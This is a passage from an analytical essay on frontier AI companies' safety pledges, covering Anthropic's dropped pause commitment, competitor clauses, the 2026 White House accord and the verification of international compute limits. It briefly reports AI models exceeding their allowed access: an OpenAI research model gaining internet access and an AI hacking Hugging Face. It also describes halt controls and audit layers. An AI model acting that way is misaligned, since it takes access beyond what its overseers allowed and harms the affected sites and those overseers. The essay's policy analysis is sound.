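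The only exception that depended on other developers was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. In that case, the company could imagine loosening its restrictions after consulting governments. An ordinary competitor would not have qualified. In a footnote, the company also rejected the excuse that other companies' models were already just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its response to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

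The second version, in October 2024, widened the exception. Under the wording in version 2.1, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. The rationale was that Anthropic would add only a little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The rest of the policy was still strict. If Anthropic couldn't protect a model even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it would not train another model as capable until its security was ready.

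Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains no general promise to pause. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't match them. It now starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

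### What replaced the pause

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. Security strong enough to stop governments from stealing a model's weights is now a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

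The company also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some it uses only internally. If it goes ahead with a dangerous model largely because rivals' models are dangerous too, it must describe how its safeguards compare with theirs, and its board must approve the report. A separate Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals the company calls "not hard commitments". By April 2026 it had launched experimental security projects and finished an internal report on data retention, meeting two of those goals, according to Anthropic (2026).

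An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations involving competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which can replace or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
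| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires Anthropic to delay in a close race where one rival is careless or nobody knows how careful that rival is. That may well be the most likely situation, and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The promise about having a lead is also limited. If Anthropic is six months ahead of a rival that keeps working, it can pause for at most six months before the promise lapses, or less if the rival speeds up.

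Later versions changed less. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations, though it said it had always been free to do so. Later that month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, makes the same three promises about competitors as version 3.0 but defines "highly capable" differently. If AI greatly sped up research while other factors slowed it enough to keep overall progress steady, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed unless its models could also replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost. The first two promises may therefore take effect later than readers of version 3.0 would have expected.

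### Anthropic's reasons

In the policy, Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for, so it was acting on a forecast, like the company in the opening example.

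Anthropic (2026) gave a longer list of reasons in its announcement. It said that tests had not clearly shown whether models were past its thresholds, that the US government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for later levels on its own. The research organisation RAND, for example, had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

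The most detailed defence of Anthropic's rewritten policy comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says he is giving his own views, not the company's. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

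He also doubted that a pause would alarm anyone. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer show that its models posed a low risk of helping someone make a weapon. More than nine months later, after a well-funded trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argued that a company that paused when the evidence was this uncertain would seem to be raising a false alarm.

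The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to stop while its rivals continued. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with a duty to explain how the company had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The old policy may have been distorting the company's judgement, as Karnofsky argues, or the company may have removed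 a limit just as it was about to matter. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it.

Anthropic could have kept the old policy until it needed to use the exception. Karnofsky thought this would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy early and explain why.

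He also rejected the idea that Anthropic was defecting first in a prisoner's dilemma, because he thought some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause by one company as "an opportunity rather than a warning". But a rival in a one-round prisoner's dilemma would behave the same way. He seems to disagree with the more hopeful, repeated version of the game, in which a rival might respond to restraint by showing restraint too.

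### Whether the company broke its word

Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy. He also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Critics say that the company's staff encouraged the impression. The blogger TheZvi collected several of these critics' accounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. When somebody complained that the policy was unclear about when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear". After the company rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant that it stated clearly where the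 lines were, not that the company would never move them.

TheZvi argues that people relied on these promises and that breaking them makes later cooperation harder, among AI companies and between companies and governments. He now treats Anthropic's commitments as statements of intent. Neither he nor Habryka says Anthropic should have paused merely because it had promised to. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and the company was right to abandon it, but that it should still be held accountable for breaking its promise. TheZvi gives Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had to release a model that broke the old rules.

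These reactions come from people who follow the company closely, so they don't show how far trust fell among others. Some of the critics had never believed the promise. Whether rivals had believed it matters most for the race between companies, and they may have had little reason to.

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first, partly because dropping the pause pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They were less worried than others, however, because they had already thought the company was unlikely to pause and because the pledge had always had an exception. They concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to keep a commitment it would not follow.

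They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on what its rivals did, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals or a board vote before releasing very capable models. Neither would have required it to fall far behind. They argued that if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

If observers outside the company mostly shared their doubts, the pledge can't have reassured competitors much. In the earlier game with six companies, a company needed to be about 92% sure that each rival would comply, so lowering its estimate for one rival from 10% to zero would make no difference to its decision.

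A pledge that few outsiders believe can still affect what happens inside a company. Karnofsky credits the old policy with getting many departments to work together on blocking users who seek help with weapons, and he thinks Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something like it. The new roadmap works the same way, but the penalty for missing a public goal is embarrassment, which is milder than having to stop training new models.

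### When every clause points at the others

OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on its rivals, adding a competitor clause in April 2025, six months after the second version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's clause was easier to trigger, because a rival only had to be about to cross a threshold, while OpenAI's applies only after a release. OpenAI's also sets a stricter limit on how far the company can lower its safeguards, which must stay more protective than the rival's.

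Other companies' commitments depend on rivals less directly. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework, published the same month, reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, so a model no more dangerous than one already available might not qualify.

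If several companies in a close race all have the same kind of clause, the result depends on what they know about each other.

| What the companies know | All have a clause like OpenAI's | All have a clause like Anthropic's in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has strong safeguards | Everyone keeps them | Everyone must match the others |
| Nobody can tell | Everyone keeps strong safeguards | Nobody has to delay |
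| One company has released a dangerous model without them | The others may lower theirs | Nobody has to delay |

The middle row matters most because companies know little about each other's unreleased work. Under a clause like OpenAI's, a company needs evidence that a rival is careless before it can loosen its safeguards, whereas under one like Anthropic's, it has to delay only if it has evidence that all its close rivals are careful. Suppose each of six companies has an 80% chance of convincing the others that its model is safe. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five of a company's rivals succeed is about 33%. The company therefore has no duty to delay about two-thirds of the time, even if most of its rivals have shown that they are careful.

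OpenAI's clause works like tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating. Anthropic's is closer to a version that starts by defecting. Two players using that version will defect forever, even though each would have cooperated if the other had done so first. Anthropic has some protection against this because it keeps its ASL-3 safeguards unconditionally and intends to publish evidence that could reassure its rivals.

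Clauses like OpenAI's can also fail if companies underestimate one another's safeguards. Suppose two companies start with safeguards worth 100 points, but each can see only 90% of the other's because some are secret. Each lowers its own to one point above what it sees. The first company sees 90 and drops to 91. The second then sees about 82 and drops to 83, and the first drops again to about 76. If they continue, both end up near 10 points, and each believes throughout that it is the more careful of the two.

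OpenAI's duty to announce any adjustment and check its effect on the overall risk should make such a spiral less likely. But that check becomes easier to pass as other companies lower their safeguards. If a terrorist group needs only one poorly protected model, the first company to drop its safeguards creates most of the danger. The second adds little and the sixth almost nothing, at least if the models are equally capable. A company that later restored its safeguards alone would barely reduce the danger, so all six would have to restore theirs together.

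In 2023 Anthropic ruled out this kind of reasoning by refusing to count rivals' models as an excuse. Version 3.0 of its policy permits the reasoning but requires the company to explain it publicly. Williams and Freund point out that the exception in the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to claim that its contribution to the danger was small even when it wasn't. The new policy doesn't remove that incentive, because Anthropic still writes its own Risk Reports and outside review is required only in narrow circumstances.

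### Whether other companies followed

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. TheZvi expected the change to make others less willing to make sacrifices for safety. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had retreated from their own pause promises by June 2026.

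That finding doesn't show that anyone copied Anthropic's rewrite, because the three companies' policies already had provisions about rivals by April 2025, ten months before the rewrite. Anthropic's own clause of October 2024 predates those versions of the three policies, but the dates alone don't show that the companies copied it. Better evidence of imitation would be a company that kept an unconditional promise until February 2026, then dropped it and cited Anthropic's decision.

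### How well the case fits the argument about doubt

The case resembles unravelling because Anthropic gave up its promise before reaching the next danger level, where it expected that keeping the promise would make no sense. But in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, players who expect defection later also defect now. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, so its current conduct mostly did not unravel.

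A collapse would be self-fulfilling only if the companies wanted to pause together and failed solely because they distrusted each other. Anthropic's statements give some support for this. Karnofsky says that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry did the same, and the appendix commits the company to delay if its close rivals are demonstrably careful. These are the stated preferences of a player in a stag hunt, though the company has not yet had to give anything up for them.

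Karnofsky, however, thought that some rivals would keep going even if they were sure that Anthropic would pause. If he is right, his pessimism did not cause the behaviour he feared. One such competitor could be enough to make the others race, as in the six-company game. If he is wrong, the revision may have helped cause a collapse that reassurance could have prevented. Outsiders can't tell which, because he didn't name the companies he had in mind.

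Doubt about rivals was only one of several reasons for the revision. Vague thresholds and the pressure to misjudge models would have been problems even with trustworthy rivals, though pausing would then have been a smaller sacrifice. Karnofsky says the revision was mainly about correcting flaws in the policy's design, while the policy itself puts the collective action problem first. Doubt probably did weaken the pledge, but mostly because Anthropic predicted that others would not pause, and there is little sign that it led companies to abandon their commitments one after another. Anthropic joined its rivals in new pledges that autumn, which suggests that it still saw some value in joint restraint, although signing a pledge is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

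## The 2026 calls for a slowdown and the White House accord

Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a joint safety pledge at the White House with executives of five other companies. The heads of several rivals had by then publicly agreed with him that AI development should slow down, but the pledge doesn't oblige anyone to slow down.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
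|---|---|
| 28 July | More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training |
| 12–13 September | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slowdown |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
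| November | Amodei proposes legislation in a second essay |
| 3 December | The companies and a White House task force agree on the accord's first deadlines |

The people who signed the July letter worked for the companies that would have to slow down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research themselves. Their appeal to a government suggests they doubted that one company could slow down alone.

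### What OpenAI's pauses show

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work on its own. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026) that the August pause covered part of the company's reinforcement learning, training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The September pause was broader. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

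OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and that a central system can now cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also now pass one review before the company's staff can use it and another before its release.

On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model".

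These pauses count against the view that competition makes unilateral restraint impossible. No treaty required them, and no rival had promised to pause at the same time. In the earlier game with six companies, a company that held back while another raced earned nothing, but a short pause evidently does a company far less harm. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first stopped only part of the company's training. A company with a one-month lead could have paused both times and still been ahead.

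OpenAI also had reasons to pause regardless of what its competitors did, since a model that gets out of its developer's control can harm the developer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of September, OpenAI was facing a class action over its AI's hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the chemical industry, Responsible Care likewise seems to have done more to prevent accidents than to cut emissions.

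The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year to protect the public before anything had gone wrong. They also don't test the argument about doubt, because OpenAI wasn't keeping a promise to its rivals and so didn't need to consider whether they would keep theirs.

### What Amodei proposed

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had been advancing since about the summer. Under his three-step plan, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, democratic governments and the industry would govern the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

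Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps need governments or competitors to take part. This is consistent with the policy Anthropic adopted in February.

According to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI company xAI, both responded favourably. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. Robert Aumann's objection to non-binding promises applies to these endorsements too, so they don't necessarily provide the reassurance that players in a stag hunt need. Support from a company that is behind is slightly more informative, because a slowdown that preserved the current ranking would keep it behind.

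The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), went further and set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. The government would be able to block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

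A company would want such a wait to apply to everyone because it could lose its lead by waiting alone. A company one month ahead of its nearest rival would keep that lead if both waited 75 days, but would fall a month and a half behind if only it waited. The law would remove the advantage of breaking the rule, so the company would have to trust only the government's ability to enforce the wait, not its rival's intentions.

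Amodei said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. He also wrote that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise applies whatever rivals do, but it depends on Anthropic's own judgement of the risk, which outsiders can't easily check.

He also described something that weakens the argument about doubt. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do so, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. If he is right, being careful can help a company recruit, which gives its rivals a reason to copy it even if they don't trust it.

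This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it is more convincing for some practices than for others. A rival can start publishing test results without losing much. But if it copies a long pause, it gives up the chance to overtake the company that paused, and a better reputation among recruits may not make up for that. Anthropic evidently didn't expect its pause pledge to spread this way, or it would have had less reason to drop it.

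### Promises, offers and endorsements

The public statements of 2026 range from firm promises to expressions of support, and the ones about speed are among the least firm.

| Statement | Who made it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic | Promised outright, and under way |
| Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | The six signatories of the accord | Promised outright |
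| Review models before staff use them and before release | OpenAI | Adopted as company policy |
| Govern the pace of AI jointly | Amodei | Depends on governments and other companies |
| Slow down AI development | Altman, Hassabis and Musk | Endorsed |
| Build tools for pacing AI research | More than 1,100 employees | Requested from the US government |
| Turn the accord's steps into law | Trump and the six signatories | Left open for later |

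A company could therefore keep every promise in the table and still develop AI as fast as it liked, as long as its models passed its own reviews. Breaking all the promises would not necessarily make its development any faster.

### What the companies agreed to on 29 September

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested the accord to Trump at a state dinner for President Xi Jinping and then drafted it, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). He had distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown (*Read the deal*, Associated Press, 2026), so it is unsurprising that the accord contains nothing about pace.

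Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company makes the chips that many AI developers use, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. The "super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's preferred name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), so the accord isn't limited to future systems that outperform people at everything.

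The text begins with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. It then sets out four layers of controls and audits, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
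2. An internal team checks that these controls are working as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the work.

This pledge is stronger than many earlier ones in one respect, because it covers training as well as release. The promise about hacking is also demanding, because it concerns what models do, and companies had recently failed to prevent such hacking.

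But unlike the 2024 Seoul commitments, the four layers don't require a company to hold back a model that is too dangerous. An auditor who checks whether controls are working as intended has to judge them against the company's own intentions. Responsible Care's auditors had a similarly narrow task.

Rugaber and colleagues add that companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to. Where that is true, a signatory can comply without changing what it does.

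Amodei later wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That reading is generous, because a company can satisfy the third layer with an auditor who visits occasionally, and the layer does not require that auditors have the access an employee would have.

### The first deadlines

The accord had no deadlines for its first nine weeks. On 3 December, the six companies met the administration's task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed on deadlines for four tasks. Each company must form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. By 31 January 2027, each must also have standards for its internal controls and an independent board committee to review how well it is carrying out the accord.

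The order is a little odd, because the auditors will arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit. That could be useful if the companies let them comment on the drafts. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the companies also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that their controls will monitor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) likewise gives January as the date for the control standards and board reviews.

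All six companies will probably meet the December deadline. Hiring an auditor costs them little, reporters will ask whether they have done it, and all six have already published safety frameworks. For the same reasons, meeting the deadline would be only weak evidence that the companies will keep harder promises. A missed deadline would be more informative, since a company could not easily blame the cost.

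### No penalty, no enforcer and no speed limit

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The task force can ask companies what they have done and has now persuaded them to accept deadlines, but nobody has announced a way to make companies comply.

Asked about misuse of AI, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could catch bad actors. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which usually acts when companies break public promises to consumers. A company that ignored the accord might have more to fear from private lawsuits. Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbot, and a court could treat a company's failure to follow its industry's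 audit rules as a sign of negligence.

On the day he hosted the signing, Trump also promised never to stifle the technology's growth and rejected calls for "guardrails". He thus ruled out using the government to limit the pace of AI development.

A more important gap for the argument about doubt is that none of the four layers requires a company to show its audit reports to its rivals or the public. The reports go to the company's own board. Google can therefore find out that OpenAI has hired an auditor, but not what the auditor found. INPO, by contrast, lets every utility's chief executive hear the others' grades. As it stands, the accord could make each company safer while doing almost nothing to reassure the others.

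The president who hosted the accord will also leave office in January 2029, so a pledge that rests on his moral authority has a fairly predictable weak point, as the 2023 executive order did. The damage, if any, depends on what the companies expect to happen next. A known end did not harm the biologists' pause of 1974, which was replaced by rules. If the signatories expect a law, they have a reason to build a good record before it arrives, but if they expect nothing to follow, they have less to gain from honouring the accord in its last year.

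### Who doubts whom

At the White House, the executives spoke as if they trusted one another. Huang said that developers were "moving together as one". None of them would have accused a competitor of bad faith at such an event, so these remarks are weak evidence of what the executives privately expect.

Amodei is more candid in his essays. In September he warned that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom", a doubt about the whole industry rather than any particular company. In November he rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". No promise by Google or OpenAI could remove that worry. In his argument, China is like the company that is certain to race in the six-company game.

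He still thinks American companies have room to slow down. If they are well ahead of Chinese companies, they can give up part of their lead to be more cautious and still stay ahead, and export controls on advanced chips would help preserve that lead as they slow down. On this view, doubt about China limits how much the companies can slow down but doesn't prevent them from slowing down at all.

Trump drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lead. He described AI as a contest with a winner, a loser and no "second place", and explained his reluctance to cooperate with China by saying, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" This is a reason to refuse even a deal that China would keep, so more reliable Chinese promises would not have answered it.

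Academic critics mostly doubted the companies' motives. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said it was crucial that the leading companies' intentions match the interests of the American public. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center spoke more directly about competition, saying that reducing the risks would require legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" that push developers towards unsafe decisions.

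According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack and that the company had ignored them. If that is accurate, the failure was inside the company. An internal safety team with a direct line to the board, as the accord requires, might help with this kind of failure even if it does nothing about competitors.

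No one predicted in these statements that a particular signatory would break the accord, or said they would ignore it because others would. Doubt about rivals seems to have mattered earlier, when the companies decided what to promise. They agreed to measures that each could safely take even if the others did not, and left out the slowdown that several had endorsed, which none could safely carry out alone for long. But Zuckerberg's opposition to a slowdown explains the omission equally well, since a text that needed his signature was unlikely to include one.

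### A first step, a substitute for law or protection for the leaders

Supporters think the parties can tighten the accord later. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into laws "over time". Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety. The December deadlines are some evidence that the accord can be tightened, because the companies accepted dates within ten weeks of signing a document that had none.

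Others think the accord will take the place of a law. Duball calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is stuck on. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" an earlier congressional report on the technology and that consensus had been elusive. Basu summed up the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing. A voluntary scheme can weaken the case for a compulsory one because legislators who don't want to act can point to the companies' audits.

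The two readings are partly compatible. A stopgap can become the model for a law if somebody in power wants one, and auditors who had spent a year inside six companies would know much more about what a law should require. But the president who would have to sign such a law has said he doesn't want to limit the technology, so for now the evidence favours the second reading.

Some critics suspect that pledges and slowdowns protect the companies already in front. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race, had been profitable for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt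 by a company to shape regulation for its own benefit.

This criticism fits the proposed law better than the accord, which places no duties on companies that didn't sign it. It is only partly convincing even for the law. Compulsory audits could be a heavy burden for a small developer, but a 60-to-90-day wait that applied only to much stronger new models would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic. The wait would entrench them only if it arrived once they were too far ahead for anyone to catch. Karpf's broader point still holds, because a company can sincerely want a slowdown and yet be the wrong one to set its terms.

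The control standards due by 31 January should help settle which reading is right. The companies could use them to specify test results that would oblige a developer to stop training a model, although the accord doesn't require this. Such a rule would restore something like the promise that Anthropic gave up in February.

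## Promises between governments on AI and the problem of checking them

A rule that made American companies stop training a model would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei and Trump both treat China as a rival that no pledge among American companies can restrain, so a lasting limit on AI would probably need a promise between governments. Governments have made several promises about AI since 2023, but most require so little that a government could hardly break them.

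### What governments have promised so far

At Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. The United States and China both signed. China did not join the 27 countries that promised in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds. The Paris statement of February 2025 contained no such thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and national security. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, whose initiatives are voluntary.

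| Promise | Who stayed out | Could a government break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Nobody who attended | Hardly, since it only promises cooperation |
| Seoul summit, May 2024 | China | Only by never producing the thresholds |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | United States, Britain | No, it sets general aims |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | No leading AI power | No, its initiatives are voluntary |
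| US-China statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Two parties only | Yes, by letting AI decide on a launch |
| US-China incident hotline, September 2026 | Two parties only | Yes, by not setting it up, but no published rule requires anyone to use it |
| US-China understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Two parties only | Yes, by the American account of it |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Nobody, as the conference works by consensus | Only by refusing to negotiate |

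The Geneva mandate is a promise to write rules on autonomous weapons and does not itself restrict them. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference gave experts two years to draft a text but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, so either could block a treaty.

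In Lima in November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes this as the two countries' only concrete understanding on AI for some time, and adds that the diplomatic channel behind their first AI talks did not survive the change of administration in Washington.

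Talks resumed in 2026 within the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and produced the hotline in September.

Stanciuc reports that the American proposal left out export controls on chips (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The White House then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, though Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

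A government that kept quiet about an accident could therefore claim that it wasn't serious enough to report. The hotline may still work without a strict duty to report, because a country whose model has escaped has a reason to warn the other country, which might otherwise mistake the damage for an attack. But a country also has a reason to hide an accident if reporting it would reveal what its models can do.

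After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be very hard to check, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds is involved in some sense, and satellite images can't show whether the officer read it.

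### A limit that a government could break

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that thinks building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has drafted a much more demanding promise. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

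The draft bans any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit to train. The draft also bars anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and it restricts research into better training methods.

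The number of computing operations is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses thresholds based on it because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to check a more direct standard. But inspectors can at least count operations, so governments would have less to argue about than if they had to agree on whether a model is safe.

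### How inspectors could check it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a technical review that draws on 18 expert interviews, identifies two things inspectors have to confirm. A country's declared computing must be what the country claims, and the country must have no undeclared computing large enough to matter.

| Check | What it can detect | How it can fail | What it could expose |
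|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Missing chips and hidden data centres | Smuggling, old chips with poor records, small scattered sites | Supply chains and the location of military computers |
| Inspecting data centres | Training disguised as ordinary use of a model | Tampered equipment, or work moved elsewhere | Building layouts, customers and security weaknesses |
| Recording training runs | Runs that are too large or use banned methods | Forged records, or chips with hidden flaws | Model weights, data and code |
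| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects of any kind | Loyal staff, good liars, or very few people who know | Trade and state secrets, and the identity of informants |

Counting advanced chips would start at the factories, because few companies can make them. Chips already in use are harder to find. MIRI's draft relies on sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence gathering and surprise inspections to trace them.

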